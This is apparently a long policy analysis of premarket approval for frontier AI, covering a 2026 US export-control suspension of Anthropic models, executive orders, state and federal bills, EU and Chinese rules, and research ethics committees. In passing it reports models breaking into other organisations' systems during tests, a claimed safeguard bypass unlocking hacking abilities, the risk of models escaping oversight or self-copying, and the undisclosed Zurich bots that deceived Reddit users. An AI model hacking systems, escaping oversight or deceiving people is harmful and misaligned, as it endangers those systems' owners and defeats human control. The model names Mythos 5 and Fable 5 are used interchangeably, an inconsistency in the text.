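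The formal order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), citing a copy seen by Bloomberg, says Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

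Officials explained the controls mostly through the press. One told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that the department acted after another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official accused Anthropic of not taking the problem seriously, and administration officials said the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Another official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

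Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that a narrow flaw in the safeguards did not justify recalling a product used by "hundreds of millions of people", and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases. It later reported that every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration.

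On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says a new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the conditions in Lutnick's letter were that Anthropic look for and fix security risks, cooperate on protocols for its models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if circumstances change or the company breaks its promises.

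Users lost the models for 18 days. They could still use Anthropic's older ones, but businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software had to switch it to another model and check that everything still worked. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that many contracts had no suitable remedy, because 18 days is too long for the usual outage credits and may be too short to justify ending the contract. Anthropic admits that the models returned with a new filter that more often blocks harmless requests during ordinary programming, which then go to an older model.

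### A licence without a published standard

In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, written for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". He argues that the government evaluated the models, withheld them and let them return, but never published what made a model too dangerous or what would make it safe enough. Anthropic had no formal appeal and had to negotiate in private. Londoño also opposes an FDA for AI, but thinks even that would be better, because a regulator set up by Congress would have to give reasons, hear objections and stay within defined powers. He wants Congress to create a process limited to significant risks.

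This criticism of the procedure is convincing, and people with other politics share it. Four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick to ask what the factual basis of the order was, whether the department had judged other models by the same standard, who would decide when to lift the order, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

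Londoño is less convincing when he says the episode shows that companies that refuse voluntary tests will face retaliation. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, so the episode suggests that cooperating offers little protection. Still, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, whose bureau administers the export rules, gave Londoño's view some support at a House hearing in July. As S&P Global (2026) reports, he said companies now know that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process. He also said the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risk and had not needed review by other departments.

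The legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries but applied to foreigners from every country. The department had also treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, so it is doubtful that answering a foreigner's question "exports" the model. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June.

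### What a withdrawal law would have changed

American drug law shows one way to combine speed with a fair hearing. The FDA must normally give a company its reasons and the chance of a hearing before withdrawing an approval. If a drug poses an imminent hazard to public health, the health secretary can suspend its approval at once but must offer a fast hearing afterwards. The secretary used this power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood.

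Under a similar law for AI, officials could still have taken Fable 5 offline on 12 June, but they would have had to describe the hazard in writing and defend that description at a hearing within days. The main question would probably have been whether the bypass gave attackers anything they could not get from other models. Anthropic and the officials who spoke to Fox Business disagreed about this, and independent experts could have tested the models to see who was right. The government might also have argued that a flaw found within three days of release suggested worse ones would follow. The law would have to specify whether such a suspicion is enough to justify taking a model offline.

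The regulator would also need a standard for how serious a flaw must be to require action. Anthropic and several other companies are drafting one that considers how much a bypass of a model's safeguards lets someone do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. These criteria are reasonable, but the regulator should set the thresholds, because the companies would benefit from high ones.

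A law could require the regulator to try the narrowest workable remedy first. The June order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic had no way to apply that limit. An order to block the disputed hacking requests until the company fixed the filter might have addressed the same danger while leaving Fable 5 available for everything else. The law could also give customers a right to notice, except in an emergency.

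A right to a hearing can also keep a bad product in use. In 2020 the FDA proposed withdrawing Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, after a large trial found no benefit. The company contested the proposal, and the drug stayed approved until 2023. A withdrawal law for AI would need to set deadlines in days or weeks and let the regulator keep a dangerous model offline during the appeal.

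## Pre-release checks in current law and in bills

The main questions about a pre-release check are whether anyone can block a release and who has to prove what. No American law in force in December 2026 requires a developer to get approval before releasing a frontier model. European law leaves most of the checking to the developer. China requires approval for public chatbots, but its officials look mainly for unacceptable answers, many of them political.

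### From "proven safe" to 30 days of early access

In early May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested on Fox Business that developers should release advanced models only once they are "proven safe", like drugs. Officials were alarmed by Anthropic's Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* says that the technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted Hassett's idea. Görgen (2026) reports in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that the president's chief of staff played it down inside the administration.

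The order that Trump was due to sign on 21 May was much milder. It invited developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before launch, and it said that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. Trump still cancelled the signing ceremony a few hours beforehand. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and the adviser David Sacks had spoken to him since the previous evening. Trump said that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

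On 2 June Trump signed a similar order, with the same disclaimer but only 30 days of access. Sacks had negotiated the shorter period while others tried to make the tests compulsory, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text in the Federal Register, is narrower than most news reports suggested. The 30 days come before the developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets it. The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. A model would not qualify if it was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological virus or because it harmed its users.

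The FDA also has 30 days to review a drug before the first human trial, and it can order a hold during that time. Under the June order, officials can examine a model and give advice, but the developer can release the model regardless of what they find.

Section 3(c) contains a narrow disclaimer that nothing "in this section" authorises a licensing, preclearance or permit requirement. Congress could still create such a requirement, and officials keep whatever powers they have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Fable 5 offline.

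Legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) discuss the case for and against the withdrawn May version in *AI Governance by Phone Call*. They accept that a 90-day review is a real drawback in a fast race, that a voluntary programme can become a template for a compulsory one, and that officials who help choose the "trusted partners" could pick winners. But they think these drawbacks are worth accepting, because without a settled process the government gets access through back channels on terms that change from case to case, and after a serious attack it would probably improvise something harsher. The export controls came less than three weeks after they published this warning.

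The order may have changed little in practice. CSIS notes that most large developers had already agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. Görgen is more worried about who does the testing. The FDA is a civilian agency whose rules are open to public comment and whose decisions companies can challenge in court. The NSA works in secret, and its job is to protect the country, which differs from protecting a chatbot's users.

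### A framework that nobody outside can read

In August the White House met the leading companies and settled the details of the voluntary reviews, but it did not publish them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reconstructs the details from press reports and a source familiar with the meeting. The framework covers closed, state-of-the-art models that present a national security risk, though the source said that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" was clearly defined. Developers submit a nearly finished model, and a mix of officials reviews it for up to 30 days.

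During that time the company's employees apparently have limited access to the model. If so, the framework restricts internal use, which most proposals for approval before release do not address. However, it seems not to cover open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that most worry US officials.

Critics with very different politics object to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger regulation, complained that a rulebook doesn't work if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer, who opposes licensing, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". A drug company, by contrast, can read the FDA's standard before it spends money on trials. Some smaller developers fear that customers will prefer "government-approved" models even though the approval has no legal force.

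### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The accord is under 400 words long, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The companies promise to have strong internal controls against cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and to keep their AI from hacking other systems "in unintended ways". Internal teams and an independent auditor are supposed to check compliance.

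The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists under SpaceX. Musk told reporters that the companies had more or less agreed to grade each other's homework. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, and Zuckerberg reportedly wrote the draft (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*).

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company should have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

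Under the accord, a company could release a model that an auditor had found dangerous without breaking any law. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Eric Barbry, a French lawyer, asked in comments to AFP who would punish a company that ignored it, but he also thought such codes are hard to dismiss while demands for regulation are growing. The accord's last paragraph says it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". That would make audits mandatory, but someone would still have to decide what happens when an audit finds a model dangerous.

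### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have gone further by passing laws that carry penalties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns.

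New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It similarly requires them to publish a framework but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, adds yearly independent audits from 2028.

None of the three requires approval, so a developer can publish its framework and test results and release the model the same day, before any official has read them. California can fine a developer that breaks its own framework, which gives the promises some force. The threat of a fine may also reward vague promises, because they are harder to break.

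### What the bills would make someone prove

Proposals for a federal law range from requiring a permit for AI development to requiring a published safety plan. Some are bills before Congress, and others are drafts or company proposals.

| Proposal | Form | Who could stop a release | What someone would have to show or do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) | House bill | A new federal department | The developer needs a permit for advanced AI; no evidence would be enough for superintelligence |
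| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Senate bill from 2025 | The government, if the developer avoids its tests | The developer must take part and hand over the model |
| Senate negotiators' draft | No text published by mid-September | The government | The government judges the model unsafe; the company can go to court |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October | A court | The government must show an imminent catastrophic risk |
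| OpenAI's blueprint | Company proposal from June | Nobody | The developer must let the government evaluate the model first |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | House bill | Nobody, under its main provisions | The developer publishes a safety plan; the largest hire licensed auditors |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June | Nobody, under its main provisions | The developer publishes a safety plan |

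Sanders and Casar's bill is the strictest. As they summarise it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would forbid anyone to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Drug law has no counterpart, because the FDA will at least consider the evidence for a new substance. The bill's definition is so broad that a strict regulator might argue that some existing models already meet it.

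Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would halt development of advanced AI short of superintelligence until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a process for reviewing models. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that such systems would then need federal approval before deployment, and that violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that the head of the department would decide what counts as "advanced" and could change the threshold as the technology improved. This would help keep the threshold current, but it would also give one official enormous power over an industry.

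If the department were slow to start or Congress gave it no money, the pause would continue. Under American drug law before 1962, by contrast, a drug was approved automatically if the regulator did not act.

OpenAI's proposal is closer to the 1938 drug law, but weaker in one respect. As Khan (2026) explains in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, CAISI would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block one. The 1938 law let the FDA reject a drug before the deadline. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, and Khan points out that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's staffing. She also notes that the proposal relies on methods that do not exist yet, such as agreed ways to measure loss of control, and that OpenAI wants CAISI to develop them with the companies it would be evaluating.

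The evaluation could still matter in lawsuits, from which OpenAI's blueprint does not offer general immunity. A company that released a model after a damning official report would have trouble persuading a court that it had been careful. But relying on lawsuits brings back the problem of damages too large for any company to pay.

A bill being negotiated in the Senate would go further. It would require developers to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. The company could challenge that decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the talks, which involve the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The senators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who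 should test the models.

In October *Politico* published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that under this bill the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the Senate bill, as Reuters described it, the model would instead stay off the market unless a judge overruled the government.

If a developer's tests cannot show whether a model would help an expert make a virus, Anthropic's draft would favour release, because officials could hardly prove that an attack was imminent. A drug with a comparable gap in its file would not get approval, because the company has the burden of proof. The draft would probably be easier to defend on free-speech grounds, and it protects companies from arbitrary officials, which Anthropic had good reason to want after June. But it gives up most of what makes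 premarket approval attractive, because officials would have to wait until a catastrophe was imminent.

The October draft is also weaker than Anthropic's June proposal. Khan describes the June proposal as similar to aviation regulation, with the government able to block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. Safety campaigners criticised the October draft, partly because it would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

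Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* explains that under the bill, nobody could deploy an advanced AI system, or publish one as open source, unless its developer took part in a federal testing programme and supplied its code, training data and weights on request. The system would not have to pass the tests, but within 360 days the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for a permanent scheme, which might include a pass mark.

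### Published plans and licensed auditors

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have tried twice to write bipartisan AI legislation. The Great American AI Act, their first attempt, was a 269-page discussion draft. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would require developers with over $500 million in revenue to publish how they identify and manage catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Developers would also have to cover the risks of using a model internally, including the risk that it escapes oversight.

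The draft sets a maximum fine of 1 million dollars a day. A company with annual revenue of 500 million earns about 1.4 million a day, so it would feel the fine badly. For a company with revenue of 50 billion, the same fine would be

$1 million ÷ ($50 billion ÷ 365) ≈ 0.7 percent of revenue.

The AI Risk Evaluation Act makes 1 million a day the minimum instead, so the penalty could rise for richer firms.

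The FRONTIER Act followed in July. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that officials could adjust. The largest developers would have to hire independent verification organisations to check how they govern and monitor their models. The Commerce Department would license these organisations, but the models themselves would not need approval before going on sale. The licensing scheme might still help prepare for a later approval law, which would need qualified testers independent of the developers.

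Most of these proposals would override some state laws. Supporters want one national standard, but Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation says that the Great American AI Act would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one. Khan warns that Congress can cancel state laws in a day, while federal evaluators may need years to develop their methods, and developers might have no effective rules in the meantime.

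### After the November elections

None of these proposals had become law by early December. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The elections improved the chances of stricter rules. Cappelletti reported in September that the Ban Superintelligence Act was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Wilkins wrote in November that it was gaining support among the incoming Democratic majority, and quoted Representative Yassamin Ansari, who wants a pause on advanced AI on "day one". But it was unclear whether moderate Democrats would vote for the act. President Trump can also veto any bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so an approval law would need his consent or many Republican votes.

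Some Republicans might vote for mandatory testing. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures close to Trump's movement asked him in May to require tests of advanced models. The FRONTIER Act has equal numbers of sponsors from each party, and two of the three Senate negotiators are Republicans. A compromise over testing therefore looks more likely than a permit requirement for all advanced development, though the negotiations could easily fail.

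Recent polls show that Americans are worried about AI, but they are weaker evidence of support for premarket approval. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73 percent feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent said slowing development would be good. Someone could hold both opinions and still prefer lawsuits or audits to required approval before release.

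In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, 64 percent of American adults said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for such a policy, and the figure combines people who want proof with people who want a permanent ban. The January 2022 poll that found 52 percent support for an FDA-style regulator was more directly about approval, but it predates ChatGPT. It would be more useful to ask people whether they would accept a wait of several months for a better model, since approval might cause such a delay.

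### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a "high-risk" system goes on sale. For most of these systems the provider carries out the assessment itself and, unlike a drug maker, doesn't need an official's approval. A company selling software that ranks job applicants, for instance, has to manage the risks, check its data, document the system and make human oversight possible. It then signs a declaration that it has met the requirements, attaches the CE mark and enters the system in a public database. National authorities can investigate later and order the company to withdraw the system.

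An outside body can refuse a certificate in some cases. The hospital tool that decides which patients see a doctor first would probably count as a medical device, and under European law many such devices already need a certificate from a "notified body", an independent organisation that a government has authorised to inspect products. The AI Act adds its own requirements to that inspection. Some biometric systems may also need an outside assessment if the provider has not followed recognised standards. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body, so the process is closer to how Europe regulates machinery than to how it regulates medicines, where public authorities decide.

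Companies do not have to do any of this yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Supporters of the delay argued, reasonably, that companies could not comply with unfinished standards. The delay shows how long even self-assessment can take to set up.

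General-purpose models have separate rules, which have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Developers that have signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each of these models, but they need not wait for its approval.

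Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw a model. The power to restrict a model could deter a reckless release. But the Commission has to act first and justify its decision, so a model whose dangers are unclear will normally reach the market.

On 21 September 2026, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, called for compulsory testing and independent review of the most advanced models. According to AFP, the United States, China, Britain, Russia and France did not sign.

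### China

Chinese developers need something like permission. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers almost any general chatbot. Provincial and national officials examine the application, test the service themselves and can send the application back. The administration's published list of services that have passed had 346 entries by the end of March 2025.

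In China, a company that builds its product on a registered model goes through a simpler local registration. This resembles the Ada Lovelace Institute's idea of reviewing the general model and then the product, but the local registration is much less demanding than a medical regulator's review would be.

A technical standard from February 2024, later the basis for a national one, describes the tests. It lists 31 risks, including content that undermines the state or socialist values, discrimination, and violations of privacy and copyright. The developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Assessors draw 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless ones. The limit on refusing harmless questions is sensible, because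 without it a developer could pass with a chatbot that refused to discuss anything difficult.

This is premarket approval in the sense that the company supplies evidence and the regulator can keep the product from the public. It differs from the medical kind in what the evidence is about. The developer does not have to show that the chatbot benefits anyone, and nobody follows a group of users for months to see whether they become lonely or dependent. The rules also exempt models that a company uses only internally or does not offer to the public in China, so they would not stop a laboratory from running a dangerous model for its own research. (China's compulsory ethics review of some AI research is a separate system.)

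The pass mark is also unsuitable for preventing rare disasters. A chatbot could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, and even a perfect score would not rule out rare failures.

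## Ethics committees in universities and companies

Most AI developers, unlike drug companies, don't need an ethics committee's permission to test what they make. But universities already have ethics committees, and some companies have set up their own boards, so several researchers have suggested using such bodies to review the effects of AI research on society.

### Why most AI development escapes review

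American IRBs oversee research on human subjects, meaning people the researchers interact with or whose identifiable private information they use. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that Stanford's IRB and others like it do not count algorithm projects as human subjects research, so most AI research there goes ahead without IRB review. An IRB would not review a project to train a model that designs toxic chemicals unless the researchers also experimented on people or used their identifiable private information.

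There is a sensible reason for the rule that IRBs must ignore the long-range effects of research. A committee that could consider every distant consequence could object to almost anything. The organisers of Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, a newer kind of committee, concede that almost every action carries some risk of harm.

The legal definition of research leaves another gap. Jordan (2019), in *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee*, points out that the Common Rule, the main American regulation on human research, covers only systematic investigations designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A company might give half its users a warmer chatbot to see whether they come back more often. Most people would consider this an experiment, but the company can classify it as product development. The Common Rule also applies mainly to research with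 federal money, which a large AI company doesn't need.

In 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of almost 690,000 users to see whether happier or sadder posts affected their moods. Researchers at Cornell University helped with the study, but Cornell's IRB decided it had no jurisdiction because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. According to Swissinfo, academics, lawyers and politicians criticised the company when the study came out in 2014, and Facebook later admitted it had gone about the study in the wrong way.

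Some companies go to an IRB voluntarily, as OpenAI did with MIT for their study of chatbots and loneliness. Many academics who use public data do not go to one. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 survey of studies based on Reddit, only 13.9 percent of which mentioned an ethics board or something similar.

### The Zurich experiment

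Even a committee that reviews a study may be unable to stop it. According to Synopsis, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write nearly 1,800 comments between November 2024 and March 2025, in more than 1,000 discussions on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The researchers did not tell anyone there that an AI was writing.

Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists some of the characters the accounts adopted, including a rape victim and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Another AI read users' old posts to guess their age, race, politics and other details, to make the arguments more persuasive. The researchers falsely told this AI that the users had given informed consent, according to the instructions published in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal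 Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

The ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had considered the plan in April 2024. The university described the project as a study of whether AI could "reduce polarization in value-based political discourse" (Ho, 2025, in the Washington Post). The project consisted of four studies, and only this one used AI bots, according to Swissinfo.

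The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The committee could not forbid anything because its opinions are not legally binding. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning as ethics committee moves to ‘stricter review’* (2025) reports that the researchers did not follow the recommendations.

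The researchers also changed the experiment without going back to the committee. According to the moderators' account, preserved in the AI Incident Database, the committee had authorised arguments based on people's values, but they switched to arguments tailored to each person. An American IRB would normally have to approve a change like this in advance.

The researchers argued that telling users they were arguing with a machine would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The first point is probably right, since people argue differently with a machine, but it doesn't explain why the researchers never approached the moderators, who say they are happy to help researchers who ask first.

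After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but declined to block publication, saying that the risks were minimal and the insights important. Reddit then threatened legal action. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers apologised and decided not to publish. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

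With a veto, the committee could have stopped this version of the study by insisting on its own advice, because the forum banned undisclosed AI comments. But it might have approved the plan anyway, since the university still considered the risks minimal after the complaint. American IRBs can also waive consent when the risk is minimal and the research would otherwise be impracticable.

Critics disagreed about the risk. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst argued that researchers must inform participants even about low risks. Sara Gilbert of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab worried that the forum may not work if members suspect they are arguing with bots. A committee that considers only the risk to each participant could easily miss this harm.

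OpenAI had already used posts from the same forum to test how persuasive its models were. It worked from a downloaded copy and did not contact anyone, and the moderators considered this very different from manipulating their members. The distinction is reasonable, but the test results could help a developer build a more persuasive model, and an IRB would have no authority over that.

### Whether the existing committees protect people

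Nobody has shown convincingly how much harm institutional review boards (IRBs) prevent. The system was decades old when the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, recommended in 2023 that officials work out how to measure its effectiveness. Researchers cannot easily compare institutions with and without an IRB, since nearly every American institution that does research on people has one.

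In an earlier investigation, reported in 2009, the GAO invented a surgical gel and a company to make it, then asked several IRBs to approve a trial on people. Two rejected the trial as too dangerous, but a commercial IRB approved it unanimously. One case doesn't show how often review fails this way, but it does show why a company should not be free to choose its own reviewer, since it could keep applying until a committee approved.

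The evidence on cost and inconsistency is better. In 2006, Lee Green and colleagues described seeking approval for the same low-risk study at 43 clinics for American veterans. They had designed the study to qualify for a quick review.

| Response | Clinics |
|---|---|
| Exempted the study from review | 1 |
| Gave it a quick review | 10 |
| Required a review by the full committee | 31 |
| Rejected it as too risky | 1 |

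The study only observed ordinary care, but its approvals took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months. At 2,000 hours a year, this is more than two years of full-time work for one person.

Defenders of IRBs reply that the most important benefit is invisible, because researchers who expect a review do not propose another Tuskegee study for the committee to reject. Local committees may also disagree with one another for good reasons, because they know their own patients. Since 2020, American rules have required most federally funded studies at several sites to use a single IRB, which should prevent much of the duplication that Green described.

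The reply about deterrence is plausible, but a committee that did nothing useful could make the same reply. The single-IRB rule is a more practical answer, and it would suit AI well because a model is the same wherever people use it and local knowledge matters less.

*Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) argues that approval has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers, and that committees should look back at studies as well as reviewing them in advance. In Zurich, a retrospective review would have revealed the researchers' change of method, but only after Reddit users had read the comments.

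### Proposals for a wider review

Jordan's design, published by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American research group, borrows from institutional biosafety committees, which review research that alters DNA. They exist because scientists in the 1970s feared that modified organisms might cause harm outside the laboratory, so the committees consider dangers to the public as well as to participants. Biologists sort organisms into four risk groups, and the committees review research on the more dangerous ones more closely.

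Jordan proposes four similar groups for AI. A program that adjusts a game to the player would be in the lowest group. A diagnostic tool that leaves doctors less able to diagnose without it would be in the second, and a machine that people become emotionally attached to might be in the third. The highest group is for irreparable harm, such as from a superintelligent system that copies itself beyond human control. For work in the lowest group, researchers would only have to notify the committee. The most dangerous projects would also go to a federal committee.

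Each local committee would have at least seven members, including AI experts and someone from outside the institution. Jordan proposes eventually adding a member to represent the AI systems themselves, much as vets represent laboratory animals. The committee would assess the risks of particular projects rather than debate the value of AI research in general.

Grading projects by risk would avoid wasting 4,680 hours on a harmless one. But grading AI is harder than grading organisms, because biologists usually know what an organism does before they assign it to a risk group. A general-purpose model could be a game-player, a diagnostic tool and a companion at once, and its developers may discover its most dangerous abilities only after training it, so the committee would need to review the model again during and after training.

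*Governing AI-Driven Health Research* (Friesen et al., 2021) is narrower in scope. It considers how existing institutional review boards, in universities and in industry, could adapt to health research that uses AI. Adapting these boards would be quicker than creating thousands of new committees, but it would leave out most AI research, which has nothing to do with health.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) draws on workshops with 42 people from public and private research institutions, and on eight interviews. The institute found that many committees lack the time and expertise to review AI, partly because members are often unpaid volunteers. Ethics committees have approved studies that claimed to detect homosexuality or criminality from people's faces. These problems suggest that sending more AI projects to the same committees would achieve little unless the committees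 changed.

The institute wants researchers to describe the likely effects of their work on society, and wants committees to include people the research may affect. For risky projects, it recommends several reviews, for example when researchers collect data and again before they publish. A review before publication would be especially useful for an open-weight model, and less so for a model that a company never intends to publish.

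### How Stanford withholds the money

Stanford has run an Ethics and Society Review since 2020. It works with the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, which funds AI research. Researchers submit a statement of at least a page with their grant application. In the first part, they describe the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. In the second, they set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how their project will apply them.

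Early applicants tended to name a danger and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers added the second part, in which applicants say what they would do about the danger.

The institute first judges the applications' scientific merit and sends a faculty panel only those it wants to fund. At least two panelists read each one. One knows the general field, and the other brings a different perspective, perhaps from philosophy or history. Each privately scores the project from 1 (no concern) to 5 (very concerned), and the whole panel discusses the projects that cause the most concern.

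All applicants get written comments, and those with the more worrying projects have to reply. The panel may then accept their answer, ask for more or arrange a meeting. The institute does not release the money until this process is complete. The panel can recommend refusing a grant, but the institute makes the final decision.

In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six of them large. It asked for replies from all six large projects and from 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every proposal. Some of the concessions it won were modest. One team wanted to build sensors that detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to watch its staff. The researchers described how they would protect data during the study, but did not explain what would happen once someone sold the technology. The panel approved the project after the researchers promised to discuss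 privacy in all their papers.

A later case was closer to the catastrophic risks that worry supporters of premarket approval. Stanford HAI (2024) describes a team that planned to predict the toxicity of new chemicals and realised, while writing its statement, that others could use the tool to design poisons. The panel pressed for stronger safeguards than the team had offered. After consulting officials and companies, the researchers concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and the review began developing its own. An ordinary IRB would probably never have reviewed the project.

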